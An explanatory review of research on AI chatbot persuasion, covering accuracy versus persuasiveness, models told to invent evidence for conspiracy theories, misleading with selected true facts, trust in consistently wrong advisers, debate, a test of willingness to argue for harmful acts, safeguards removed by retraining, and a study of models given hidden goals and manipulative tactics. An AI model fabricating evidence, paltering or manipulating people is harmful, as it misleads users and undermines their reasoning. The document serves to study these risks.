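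Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what someone could achieve by combining the best model, prompt, training and personalisation. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive, then looked at how people had actually responded. The effect in these conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. They contained an average of 22.5 claims rather than 5.6, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate rather than 16%. That works out to roughly 16 accurate and 7 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with 5 and 1 in the average conversation.

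Some of the other results don't fit a simple trade-off between persuasion and accuracy:

- Among models with the same post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Ten times as much computing power went with a 5-point rise in the share of accurate claims.
- The least accurate model of all was also the least persuasive. Only 40% of the smallest Qwen model's claims were accurate, and its effect was 1.2 points.
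- Supervised fine-tuning raised the Llama models' accuracy by 4.9 points without making them less persuasive. Many of the conversations they learned to imitate came from GPT-4o, a more accurate model, which may explain the improvement.
- In the third experiment, the reward model made commercial models 0.8 points more persuasive with no detectable loss of accuracy.

A better model can be both more persuasive and more accurate than a weak one, so more persuasive models are not always less accurate. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy is clearest when the same model is instructed to use more evidence, and when one commercial model is compared with its successor.

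### Do the false claims do the persuading?

Even where persuasion rises as accuracy falls, the inaccurate claims may not be the cause. Suppose two chatbots argue for the lower speed limit. Each moves opinion by 6 points through its general manner, plus 0.3 points for every claim it makes, true or false. The last two rows show what would happen if only their accuracy changed.

| Chatbot | Claims | Accurate | False claims | Persuasive effect |
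|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 10 | 90% | 1 | 6 + 10 × 0.3 = 9 |
| Talkative | 30 | 70% | 9 | 6 + 30 × 0.3 = 15 |
| Terse, with more errors | 10 | 70% | 3 | 9 |
| Talkative, with errors corrected | 30 | 90% | 3 | 15 |

The talkative chatbot is more persuasive and less accurate than the terse one, but only because it makes more claims. Correcting six of its false claims doesn't make it less persuasive, and adding errors to the terse chatbot's answers doesn't make them more persuasive.

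The talkative chatbot would be more persuasive even if false claims had no effect. Its 21 true claims would give it 6 + 21 × 0.3 = 12.3 points, compared with 6 + 9 × 0.3 = 8.7 for the terse one. People who talked to the talkative chatbot would still hear nine false claims instead of one.

To see whether the real data look like this, Hackenburg and colleagues fitted an equation to the average results of all their conditions:

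effect = *a* + *b* × (all claims) + *c* × (inaccurate claims)

One more accurate claim changes the predicted effect by *b*, while one more inaccurate claim changes it by *b* + *c* because it counts towards both the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones. If inaccurate claims were more persuasive than accurate ones, *c* would be positive.

| Set of conversations | *b* | *c* | One more accurate claim | One more inaccurate claim |
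|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, many models | 1.21 | −3.45 | +1.21 | −2.24 |
| First experiment, GPT-4o only | 0.43 | −0.20 | +0.43 | +0.23 |
| Second experiment | 0.49 | −0.35 | +0.49 | +0.14 |
| Third experiment | 0.31 | −0.30 | +0.31 | +0.01 |

*c* is negative in all four sets and clearly different from zero in the first and last. With the total number of claims held fixed, conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive, and may have been less so. In the third experiment, each extra accurate claim was associated with a gain of 0.31 points, and each extra inaccurate claim with almost no gain.

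These numbers don't prove that people resist false claims. The first set includes several tiny models that wrote poorly and got facts wrong, so inaccuracy is partly a proxy for bad writing. Grok 3 may skew the last set in a similar way. With the prompt for facts and evidence, it made roughly as many accurate claims as GPT-4.5 (about 16 per conversation) and about 13 more inaccurate ones, but it was 3.7 points less persuasive. The extra errors may have put people off, or Grok 3 may have argued less well in some other way. In the 2026 contest with human experts, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

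In a more direct test, Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information and compared it with the same model under the ordinary prompt for facts and evidence. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.51 points, but persuasion didn't rise. It fell by an estimated 0.73 points, which could easily be chance (*p* = .157).

This result is weaker than it sounds, because the instruction barely changed the model's accuracy. The ordinary prompt produced about nine claims per conversation, so a 2.51-percentage-point increase in the share of false claims means the "deceptive" model made about 0.23 more false claims per conversation, or one extra in every four conversations. Even if each false claim were a full point more persuasive than the true claim it replaced, the average effect would rise by only 0.23 points. The experiment couldn't rule out an increase of that size,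 because the 95% interval for the measured change runs from −1.74 to 0.28. A proper test needs a much larger difference in accuracy between the two groups.

### Too few good facts, or too much confidence

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that carried out the study with several universities, gives one possible explanation for why accuracy falls as persuasion rises in *How do AI models persuade?* (2025). A model that has to keep producing claims may run out of facts it can state reliably and turn to less reliable ones. AISI stresses that the results don't show that inaccurate claims are more persuasive than accurate ones.

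The published averages fit this explanation fairly well. The March 2025 GPT-4o made 27.8 claims with the prompt for facts and evidence and 9.4 with the other prompts. A rough estimate of the accuracy of the extra claims is:

(27.8 × 0.62 − 9.4 × 0.78) / (27.8 − 9.4) = 9.9 / 18.4 ≈ 54%

So if its first nine or so claims were as accurate as usual, only about half of the additional ones were. The same calculation gives about 66% for GPT-4.5, 28% for Grok 3, and 82% for the August 2024 GPT-4o, which added only eight claims. The additional claims were less accurate in models that added more of them.

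A shortage of facts can't be the whole explanation, though. The August 2024 GPT-4o made 10.9 claims with the prompt for facts and evidence, and 84% were accurate. The March 2025 version made slightly fewer claims with the other prompts (9.4), but only 78% were accurate. The newer version presumably has no fewer facts to draw on, so OpenAI's post-training may have made it more likely to state things it had little basis for.

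That points to a second explanation, that training rewards confident detail. The reward model in this study was trained only to predict changes of opinion. If people found "crashes fell by 23%" more convincing than "crashes seem to have fallen", it would have scored the precise figure higher whether or not the figure was right. As far as outsiders know, commercial developers don't train their models to change political opinions. But training on users' ratings could have a similar effect if users prefer answers that sound specific and sure.

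The evidence for this explanation is also limited. The reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by only 2.2 points, and part of that drop could come from the extra 1.15 claims they made per conversation. OpenAI's update had a much larger effect, but the company's methods are not public, so researchers can't tell which part of the training was responsible.

The two explanations have different remedies. If models run out of facts, giving them a search engine or a good file of evidence should help. If training has made them favor confident detail, they may embellish even with plenty of evidence, and developers would also have to reward accuracy.

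An experiment that directly measures the faithfulness of argumentative summaries could separate these two explanations. Researchers could give a model a file of 40 verified findings and ask it to argue a case with 10, 30 or 60 claims. If the problem is a shortage of findings, the first two summaries should be faithful and the third should contain a lot of invention. If the problem is confident detail, the model should sharpen or invent figures even in the shortest summary.

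### Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

A companion study with some of the same researchers, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature* in the same week. It tested AI persuasion during the campaigns for the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The researchers randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates.

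The conversations changed people's preferences between the candidates more than traditional video advertisements typically do. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on both studies, reports that the effects in the US election were strongest among people who initially opposed the model's candidate. Talking about the candidate's policies worked better than talking about personality. In a separate test, 500 people discussed a proposal to legalise psychedelics in Massachusetts. Scientific American reports that this test produced the largest shift of opinion in the study.

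Lin and colleagues also found that the models relied mainly on relevant facts and evidence, not on sophisticated psychological techniques. The researchers had instructed the models to make a respectful case based on arguments, so this finding alone doesn't show that facts made them persuasive. But the researchers also told some models not to use any factual claims, and *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*, describes the resulting loss of persuasiveness as substantial. This is better evidence that facts matter than a correlation between claims and persuasion, although a chatbot barred from mentioning facts could also be less persuasive because it seems evasive.

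In all three countries, models that supported the candidate on the right made more inaccurate claims than those that supported the candidate on the left. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, told Scientific American that the pro-Trump model in particular made "way more inaccurate claims", although the models mostly stuck to the facts. The difference appeared across several AI models, so it doesn't come from one company's training alone.

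Nature Asia (2025) quotes Vargiu and Nai's warning that AI persuasion can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". They suggest that the models have different amounts of information about the two sides. This suggestion is close to AISI's explanation, because a model with fewer true facts in favour of one candidate will run out of them sooner.

Another possibility is that the models repeated false statements made by the candidates or their supporters. The automated fact-checker may also have relied on left-leaning sources. And three elections are too small a sample to show that arguments for right-wing policies are generally less accurate.

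The difference also can't show whether inaccuracy helps or hurts persuasion. If the models were less persuasive when they argued for the candidates on the right, their errors might be the reason, but the candidates, the voters who opposed them and the available arguments also differed. To isolate the effect of accuracy, researchers would have to vary it in arguments for a single candidate.

The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which might have made them wary. In a real campaign, a chatbot might not disclose its purpose, but voters could also ignore it.

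### A hopeful reading and a worried one

*Language models are persuasive* (Stafford, 2025), a newsletter essay about both studies, argues that the results are good news for human rationality. The models persuaded people with evidence and arguments, not by discovering secret words that control them. Evidence and arguments worked better than the tricks that psychologists have studied for decades, and personalisation, which many people had feared, added very little. People who change their minds when they learn something relevant are behaving roughly as they should.

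Stafford also expects competition to limit the damage. A voter who hears one side's chatbot will probably hear the other side's too, and the side the facts support should have an advantage in the long run. People trust these models now, but if the models start to spread lies, that trust will fade and they will lose their persuasive power. Books can also contain lies, and societies have found ways to cope with that.

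The same results can also be read as worrying, because people responded to claims that looked like evidence, and in the most persuasive conversations nearly a third of those claims were inaccurate. Someone who changes their mind because of an invented crash statistic is responding to a reason, but a false one. Being open to evidence protects people only if they can tell whether the evidence is real. Stafford recognises part of this problem, comparing the models' inaccuracy to "bullshit" in the philosophical sense, which is speech meant to have an effect, whether or not it is true.

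Which reading is right depends partly on why accuracy falls. If it falls because models run out of good facts, the side with more facts in its favour can make more claims before it has to invent any. The negative values of *c* also slightly favour Stafford's reading, because they suggest that inventing claims may not help a persuader. But if false claims persuade about as well as true ones, as the 2026 contest suggests, a side with few facts can make up the difference by inventing more.

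A bigger problem with Stafford's argument about trust is that people can withdraw their trust only if they find out that a model has misled them. In the 2026 contest, the share of inaccurate claims had almost no relationship with people's sense that their partner had lied. Journalists, opponents and fact-checkers would therefore have to do most of the correcting, but they can't see what a chatbot says in a private conversation unless someone shows it to them.

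## Whether false arguments persuade as well as true ones

To test whether truth itself helps a persuader, researchers can randomly assign a single model to argue for the true side or the false one. Comparing accurate chatbots with inaccurate ones can't isolate the effect of truth, because the chatbots also differ in how well they write and how many claims they make.

Suppose researchers ask whether injury crashes fell in most of the ten towns that lowered their speed limits. Crashes fell in six, so the answer is yes. The researchers find people who don't know this and randomly assign half to a chatbot that argues for yes and half to the same chatbot arguing for no. If the first group moves further towards its chatbot's answer, the truth of that answer must have helped, either because people recognised it was true or because a true answer has better evidence behind it.

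This design varies whether the chatbot's position is true, but it doesn't control whether each claim is true. The chatbot that argues for "no" can still make many true claims about the four towns where crashes didn't fall.

A fair comparison of true and false arguments also needs people to have equal room to move toward the right answer and toward the wrong one. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people earned money for right answers in a quiz while Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for either the right or the wrong answer to each question, chosen at random. People chose the right answer 82% of the time when Claude argued for it, and the wrong answer 45% of the time when Claude argued for that. This gap doesn't show that true arguments persuade better, because people who took the quiz alone were already right 70%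 of the time. Compared with them, Claude raised accuracy by 12 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15 points when it argued for the wrong one.

Even that comparison is uneven, because about 30 in every 100 answers were wrong and could be corrected, while 70 were right and could be spoiled. On balance, Claude corrected 41% of the wrong answers (12.2/29.8) and spoiled 22% of the right ones (15.1/70.2). False arguments therefore had the larger effect as a share of all answers, but true arguments had the larger effect as a share of the answers they could change. Experiments that start with undecided people mostly avoid this problem.

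### The case for a truth advantage

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than most of us assume. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, draw on his work to explain why truth might have an advantage:

1. Strong arguments move people more than weak ones.
2. True positions have more strong arguments in their favour.
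3. So if two persuaders are equally skilled, the one with the truth on its side should change more minds.

If this is right, AI-written arguments could even be good for public debate. When anyone can produce unlimited arguments, their quality matters more, and the side arguing for the truth has better ones.

The weak point is the second step, which assumes that persuaders use real evidence or that listeners can tell when they don't.

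Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, cite Mercier and John Stuart Mill for the related idea that false positions do worse in debate. Defending a false position may lead the speaker into contradictions or bad reasoning that listeners can spot, if someone asks the right questions.

In the experiments so far, true arguments persuaded unsure people little or no better than false ones when the model was free to lie. True arguments had a larger advantage when the model had to use accurate facts, when listeners were already confident of the right answer, and when a second model argued the other side. Nearly all of this evidence comes from conversations and concerns whether claims are true, not whether they are faithful to a source file.

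### Promoting and debunking conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. A model then argued for or against the theory, typically for five to ten minutes, and people rated their belief again. An automated fact-check found 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so the position against a theory was nearly always the correct one.

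In three of the experiments, the instructions explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence for either side. Experiment 3 instead required the model to use accurate information.

| Experiment | Model | Could it lie? | Rise in belief when it promoted the theory | Fall in belief when it debunked the theory | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o without safeguards | Yes | 13.6 | 12.1 | 27% |
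| 2 | GPT-4o | Yes | 11.9 | 12.9 | 23% |
| 3 | GPT-4o | No | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6% |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |
| 4 | Grok 4 | Yes | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |

An earlier version of the paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, covered only the first three experiments. The fourth experiment also tested GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against conspiracy theories even when instructed to promote them, so belief fell by 14 points.

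When the other models, Claude, Gemini and Grok, could lie, they promoted conspiracy theories about as well as they debunked them, averaging 20.1 points for promoting and 20.3 for debunking. The 95% intervals are consistent with a truth advantage of up to only about 1 point in the first experiment and about 3.6 points in the second.

The figures are changes between ratings given before and after the conversation, because the experiments had no control group. Costello and colleagues justify this with earlier studies in which people who chatted about something unrelated hardly changed their beliefs. But even a small drift would change the gap between promoting and debunking by twice its size. If talking to any chatbot lowered belief by 1 point, the true effects in the first experiment would be 14.6 points for promoting and 11.1 for debunking.

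When promoting a theory, Claude made far fewer false claims than Gemini or Grok but raised belief in the theory the most. Making more false claims therefore didn't make these models more persuasive, although three models are too few to establish a pattern.

In the first experiment, people also liked the model better when it promoted the theory than when it debunked it. They rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and said it gave them more new information (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10) and was more collaborative. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more. The second experiment gave similar results. Costello and colleagues suggest that people felt affirmed, because they had chosen theories they found partly credible. But the paper also reports that across all four experiments, people rated the model more highly when it debunked. It doesn't explain the discrepancy. The pattern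 may have reversed in the later experiments, or one of the statements may be wrong.

Very large changes were more common after debunking. In the first experiment, belief fell by at least 40 points for 16% of people who heard the case against their theory, and rose by at least 40 for 7% of those who heard the case for it. This could mean that truth has an advantage when people change their minds completely. But the scale may explain part of the difference. Only people who started at 60 or below could rise by 40 points, and only those who started at 40 or above could fall by 40. The average starting point was 55, so more people probably had room for a large fall.

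### Corrections and social media posts

Everyone who heard the case for a conspiracy theory then learned that the model might have lied, and talked to a second model that rebutted the first one's false claims. One participant in the second experiment, for example, was initially 49% sure that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after the correction.

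In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by an average of 19.2 points, leaving people 5.8 points below where they had started. Costello and colleagues conclude that the correction more than undid the damage, which is true relative to people's starting beliefs. But people who had heard only the case against their theory ended up 12.1 points below where they had started. Compared with them, people who had heard the false arguments and then the correction still rated their belief about 6 points higher.

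The conditions were also unusually good for correcting people. The second model had the full transcript, replied to each false claim, and spoke to people immediately, whereas people misled by a chatbot at home may never see its claims rebutted.

In the fourth experiment, people also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking had a clearly larger effect on these posts than arguing for the theory. After debunking, the share of people who would publish a post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the share who would publish a post in favour rose by only about 9 points, which could be due to chance. With Gemini, it rose by about 4.

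In conversations where the model argued its assigned side, debunking a theory had about three times as much effect on what people would publish as promoting it did. Costello and colleagues attribute this to caution, since sharing false information can damage a person's reputation. Debunking made people less willing to spread the theory even when it didn't reduce their belief in it.

Participants might also have written what they thought the researchers wanted. Costello and colleagues reply that the same pressure should have affected the belief ratings, where promotion worked well. This is only partly convincing, because admitting to a private suspicion in a survey is less embarrassing than writing a post about it. But people would feel some of that embarrassment on a real social network too, so it may help explain why false beliefs spread less easily than they form.

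### Telling the model to use only accurate facts

In the third experiment, the researchers no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to always use "accurate and truthful arguments" while still trying to persuade. The share of false claims fell from 23% to 6% when it promoted a theory, and was already low and hardly changed when it debunked one. Promotion raised belief by 4.6 points, about 62% less than the earlier 11.9, while debunking remained about as effective as before.

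Part of the reduction came from the model changing sides. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't do so. It often began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. The average change *x* in the other 85.2% must therefore satisfy:

0.852 × *x* + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 4.55

This gives *x* ≈ 7.8. Of the reduction of about 7.4 points, roughly 4.1 (11.9 − 7.8) came from weaker arguments and roughly 3.3 (7.8 − 4.55) from changes of side. By this estimate, weaker arguments contributed slightly more, although Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to changes of side.

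The model could still mislead people with facts that were nearly all true. Costello and colleagues call this *paltering*, or using true statements to create a false impression. A model can do it by emphasising suspicious details, leaving out context, or placing two true claims side by side so they seem connected. The summary of five successful towns misleads readers in the same way, even though it passes a claim-by-claim check.

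Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, also seems to have worked when the model was free to lie. In the most accurate quarter of the conversations that promoted a theory, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second, almost as much as in the average conversation. Accuracy was not randomly assigned, so those conversations may have been about theories with better evidence.

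The same problem affects the 7.8-point estimate, because the model probably changed sides most often on the theories that were hardest to support. The second and third experiments also recruited people separately, and participants in the third were about 11 years younger on average. But debunking had a similar effect in both experiments, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to explain such a large fall in the effect of promotion.

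These two experiments suggest that the truth advantage came more from limits on the speaker than from listeners' judgement. Listeners didn't favour the true side when both sides could lie. The true side had more facts to draw on when both had to use them, as the second step of the argument predicts. But the instruction can help only if the model can distinguish true claims from false ones. Its training data covers famous conspiracy theories well, but probably has little on a local crash statistic.

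### Does a bad record make people cautious?

People often use the same assistant repeatedly, so they might learn to distrust one that keeps misleading them. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments with questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a canoe into the water (it falls). Each question had two possible answers, and people initially chose the right one about half the time.

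People then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and either GPT-5 or another person in the fourth. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often the AI adviser persuaded people in the fifth conversation.

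| Experiment | Did people learn the right answer after each conversation? | Adviser previously always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 55% | |

The rates in the third experiment are lower because each person had already answered the last question correctly, with about 95% confidence, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer.

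The adviser's record mattered only when people learned the right answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. Even with feedback, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded 61% of people in the first experiment, where they felt unsure about the last question. People also couldn't tell whether it was making honest mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

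People sometimes resisted the AI's false answers without becoming more suspicious of it. In the third experiment's early conversations without feedback, the AI persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when its answer was true, but only 48% when its answer was false. Yet these false answers didn't make the AI less persuasive in the last conversation. People may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

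Liu and colleagues' quiz takers did become more cautious. The share who accepted a wrong answer that Claude argued for fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, with no clear decline in the share who accepted a right one. The quiz takers had ten conversations and earned money for accuracy, while Jones and colleagues' participants had five and earned nothing extra for being right. Either difference could have made the quiz takers more alert.

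### Truth helps people who already know something

Jones and colleagues also randomly assigned whether the adviser's last answer was true in three of their experiments. In the first two, which used questions people felt unsure about, true answers were no more persuasive than false ones. In the fourth, which used questions people felt sure about, GPT-5 persuaded them 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The gap was larger for human advisers, who persuaded people 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones.

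The researchers then combined 677 conversations in which an AI adviser disagreed with someone and its record couldn't affect the comparison between true and false answers. Their statistical model predicts these success rates:

| Person's confidence in their first answer | Person is wrong, AI argues for the truth | Person is right, AI argues for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% |
| 90% | 77% | 60% |

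Confidence protected people from persuasion mainly when they were right. Someone who is right and confident probably knows a fact that conflicts with the AI's argument, while someone who is wrong and confident has fewer facts to counter it with. This supports Mercier's view that people can tell good reasons from bad ones, but only if they know enough about the subject. It may also explain why true arguments persuaded no better than false ones in Costello and colleagues' first two experiments, which recruited only people who were unsure.

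Such knowledge was uncommon. People gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong, so only about 12% of initial answers were both confident and right (0.21 × 0.55). The researchers chose questions that people found hard, but people also tend to consult an AI about things they don't know.

Some of the truth advantage arose because the AI advisers sometimes gave up false positions. They did so in 8% of the conversations in which they argued for a falsehood, but gave up a true position in only one of 1,467 conversations. Nearly half of these cases came from one question, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. A starter that reaches full size on day 10 must be half that size on day 9, so GPT-4.5 had trouble defending the false answer, day 5. GPT-5 never gave up a position in 702 conversations, although the researchers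 had removed the sourdough question by then. If newer models can defend false positions more consistently, this part of the truth advantage will shrink.

Human advisers did worst when they argued for a false answer that they believed to be false. In the last conversation, they succeeded 26% of the time in that situation, compared with 43% when they argued for a false answer they had initially chosen themselves. People may find it hard to argue convincingly against their own beliefs, but an AI doesn't seem to have the same difficulty.

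### Short written explanations

The truth advantage disappeared when the AI gave its answer without any argument. In the third experiment's early rounds without feedback, true one-line hints won over 25% of those who disagreed, and false ones won over 32%. Jones and colleagues suggest that discussion helps expose the weaknesses of false positions. A written summary falls between a hint and a conversation, because it gives reasons but readers can't question it.

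In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), people rated how true a news headline was from 1 to 5, saw a verdict from GPT-3, a much older model, and could then revise their rating. Some saw only the verdict, "true" or "false", and others also saw a short explanation. Deceptive explanations changed ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points more than honest ones.

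This doesn't show that lies are inherently more persuasive, because deceptive explanations may again have had more room to change people's ratings. If people's first ratings mostly leaned toward the correct answer, an honest explanation would confirm them and a deceptive one would push against them. The labels may also be unreliable. One printed example, from a separate set of trivia questions, treats "the black box in a plane is black" as true and labels the explanation that it is orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange.

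Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines less when their reasons wouldn't have proved the verdict even if true. Readers therefore seem to notice some bad reasoning, which supports the first step of the argument for a truth advantage. They can tell from the text alone whether a reason supports a conclusion, but they usually have to look elsewhere to find out whether the reason is true.

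### Hearing both sides

An opposing debater can supply the knowledge that listeners lack. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge whether factual claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the pandemic and half held sceptical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds, and people could question them. In others, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one side, which was correct about half the time. All the AI advisers had relevant sources and cited them.

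Hearing both sides raised the share of correct judgements from 63% to 70%. With one adviser it went from 61% to 60%. The published percentages also make it possible to work out how many people changed their minds in each direction:

| | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| One adviser | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |

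Debate corrected about the same share of wrong answers as a single adviser did, but people abandoned half as many right answers after a debate. This protection was strongest for people with mainstream views, whose accuracy fell from 63% to 56% after they heard a single adviser.

In the single-adviser sessions, too, advisers were more persuasive when they were right. When they disagreed with someone, they corrected 62 of 83 wrong answers (75%) and talked people out of 71 of 140 right ones (51%). Accuracy didn't improve, because advisers disagreed with right answers more often than with wrong ones. A persuader can therefore be more effective when it is right and still make its audience less accurate, if most of the people it argues against are already right.

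Citing sources evidently wasn't enough protection, since the single adviser cited them too. The improvement most likely came from the opponent's replies, but people in the debates also heard from two advisers instead of one, so they may have received more information. Comparing the debates with a test in which both advisers argue for the same side would show how much the disagreement contributes.

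## What the findings mean for misuse

Someone who wants to mislead people with AI gains from inventing evidence only if it persuades better than the true evidence available. In the experiments that checked conversations for factual accuracy, false claims seemed at best about as persuasive as true ones, so inventing evidence helps mainly when a persuader has too few true claims to make.

If so, accuracy rules should reduce persuasion most when the position itself is false. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate facts reduced its persuasive effect by about 62% when it promoted conspiracy theories, nearly all of them false. A campaign over the speed limit would lose much less, because it can use plenty of true findings. Even in the most persuasive conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues collected in 2025, about 70% of the claims were accurate.

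A company can enforce the rule on the chatbot it hosts, but anyone can download an open-weight model, whose files the developer has published, and run it without the rule. Fact-checkers can work without the persuader's cooperation, but they need to see the text, so a lie is more likely to be caught in a published summary than in a private conversation.

### True facts, chosen to mislead

Neither an accuracy rule nor a fact-checker stops someone from picking favourable facts. Suppose a resident thinks two possibilities equally likely: lower limits cut crashes in 80% of towns, or in only 50%. The resident then reads the summary that describes five successes and leaves out the four failures. Bayes' rule gives the belief a careful reasoner would end up with:

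| What the resident knows | How strongly the evidence favours "80%" | Belief in "80%" |
|---|---|---|
| Five successes, which the resident takes to be typical | (0.8/0.5)⁵ ≈ 10.5 to 1 | 91% |
| Five successes that an advocate picked from ten towns | 0.994/0.623 ≈ 1.6 to 1 | 61% |
| All six successes and four failures | (0.8/0.5)⁶ × (0.2/0.5)⁴ ≈ 0.43 to 1 | 30% |

The second row assumes that the advocate would present five successes whenever limits worked in at least five of the ten towns. The chance of that is 99.4% if limits work in 80% of towns and 62.3% if they work in half.

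Every sentence in the summary is true, but it moves a trusting reader to 91%, when the full file would have moved them to 30%. A resident who knows the summary is selective avoids most of the unwarranted rise but still ends up above 50%, because only the omitted failures can show that the limits often didn't work.

Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that honest persuasion could be powerful even when the evidence isn't selected to favor one side. The easiest way to get someone to act is to find an action that benefits them and show them the evidence. An AI could be far better than people at finding actions that benefit both its target and whoever deploys it. Binder therefore expects AI to be able to persuade people much better than humans can, even if it uses only honest methods.

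This kind of persuader can only promote actions that are good for the target, which rules out most fraud, but those actions can still harm other people. For example, a developer could truthfully show every household on one street that diverting traffic to the next street would make their own street quieter.

### Testing whether models are willing

A model that can mislead people may still refuse to try. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a test that counts attempts to persuade, whether or not they succeed. The test has 600 topics in six groups of 100: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, arguments for weakening human control of AI, and acts that nearly everyone considers harmful, such as human trafficking.

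The model under test argues for a statement over three rounds. GPT-4o plays a user who initially rejects the statement, and also labels whether each message is an attempt to persuade. Another program checks for refusals. Because no real person reads the arguments, the researchers can include topics that would be unethical to test on people.

Every model argued for the harmless statements. On the clearly harmful ones, GPT-4o tried to persuade on 59 of 100 topics, and Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did so on around 30%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet nearly always refused. The researchers then asked GPT-4o to help carry out the same harmful acts, and it refused every time. Its safeguards evidently caught requests for help with a harmful act much better than requests to persuade someone else to commit it.

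Three researchers labelled a sample of the messages, and GPT-4o's labels agreed with the majority of them 84% of the time (kappa 0.66). When Kowal and colleagues used other models to play the user and label the messages, the rate at which GPT-4o attempted persuasion on harmful topics ranged from 56% to 74%, so the exact rate is uncertain but was above half in every version. The labeller was poor at grading how strong an attempt was, so the test shows little about how well the models can persuade.

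FAR.AI, the research organisation that led the work, says in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that OpenAI and Google made fixes after it told them about the test. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that when FAR.AI repeated the test in early 2026, the newer GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade on extreme topics, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Google had improved the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a fix to one model may not carry over to the next.

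Open-weight models add to the problem. Begmuratov ran part of the test on four of them in a small 2026 project, and they argued for conspiracy theories 85% to 100% of the time. Retraining can also remove a model's safeguards. After Kowal and colleagues retrained GPT-4o, it refused at most 2% of the time on any type of harmful topic, down from between 9% and 39%.

A malicious user needs only one capable model that complies, so refusals by most of the leading models give much less protection than the average refusal rate suggests. They do stop people who won't bother to switch models.

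### Do manipulative tactics persuade more?

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models will manipulate people and how this affects real people. They define manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Their nine experiments had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India and covered public policy, investments and health supplements.

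The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups:

- The first talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
- The second talked with the same model and the same kind of hidden goal, but its instructions didn't mention the tactics and told it not to deceive or invent misinformation.
- The third read a set of cards that favoured one side.

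A model judge searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the replying model was told to use them and in 8.8% when it wasn't.

On policy, both versions of the AI changed beliefs more than the cards did. The researchers found no significant difference between the two versions, even though the one told to manipulate gave more than three times as many manipulative replies. On investments, the instruction to manipulate made people more likely to strengthen a view they already leaned towards, but no more likely to switch sides. On health supplements, it did make them more likely to switch.

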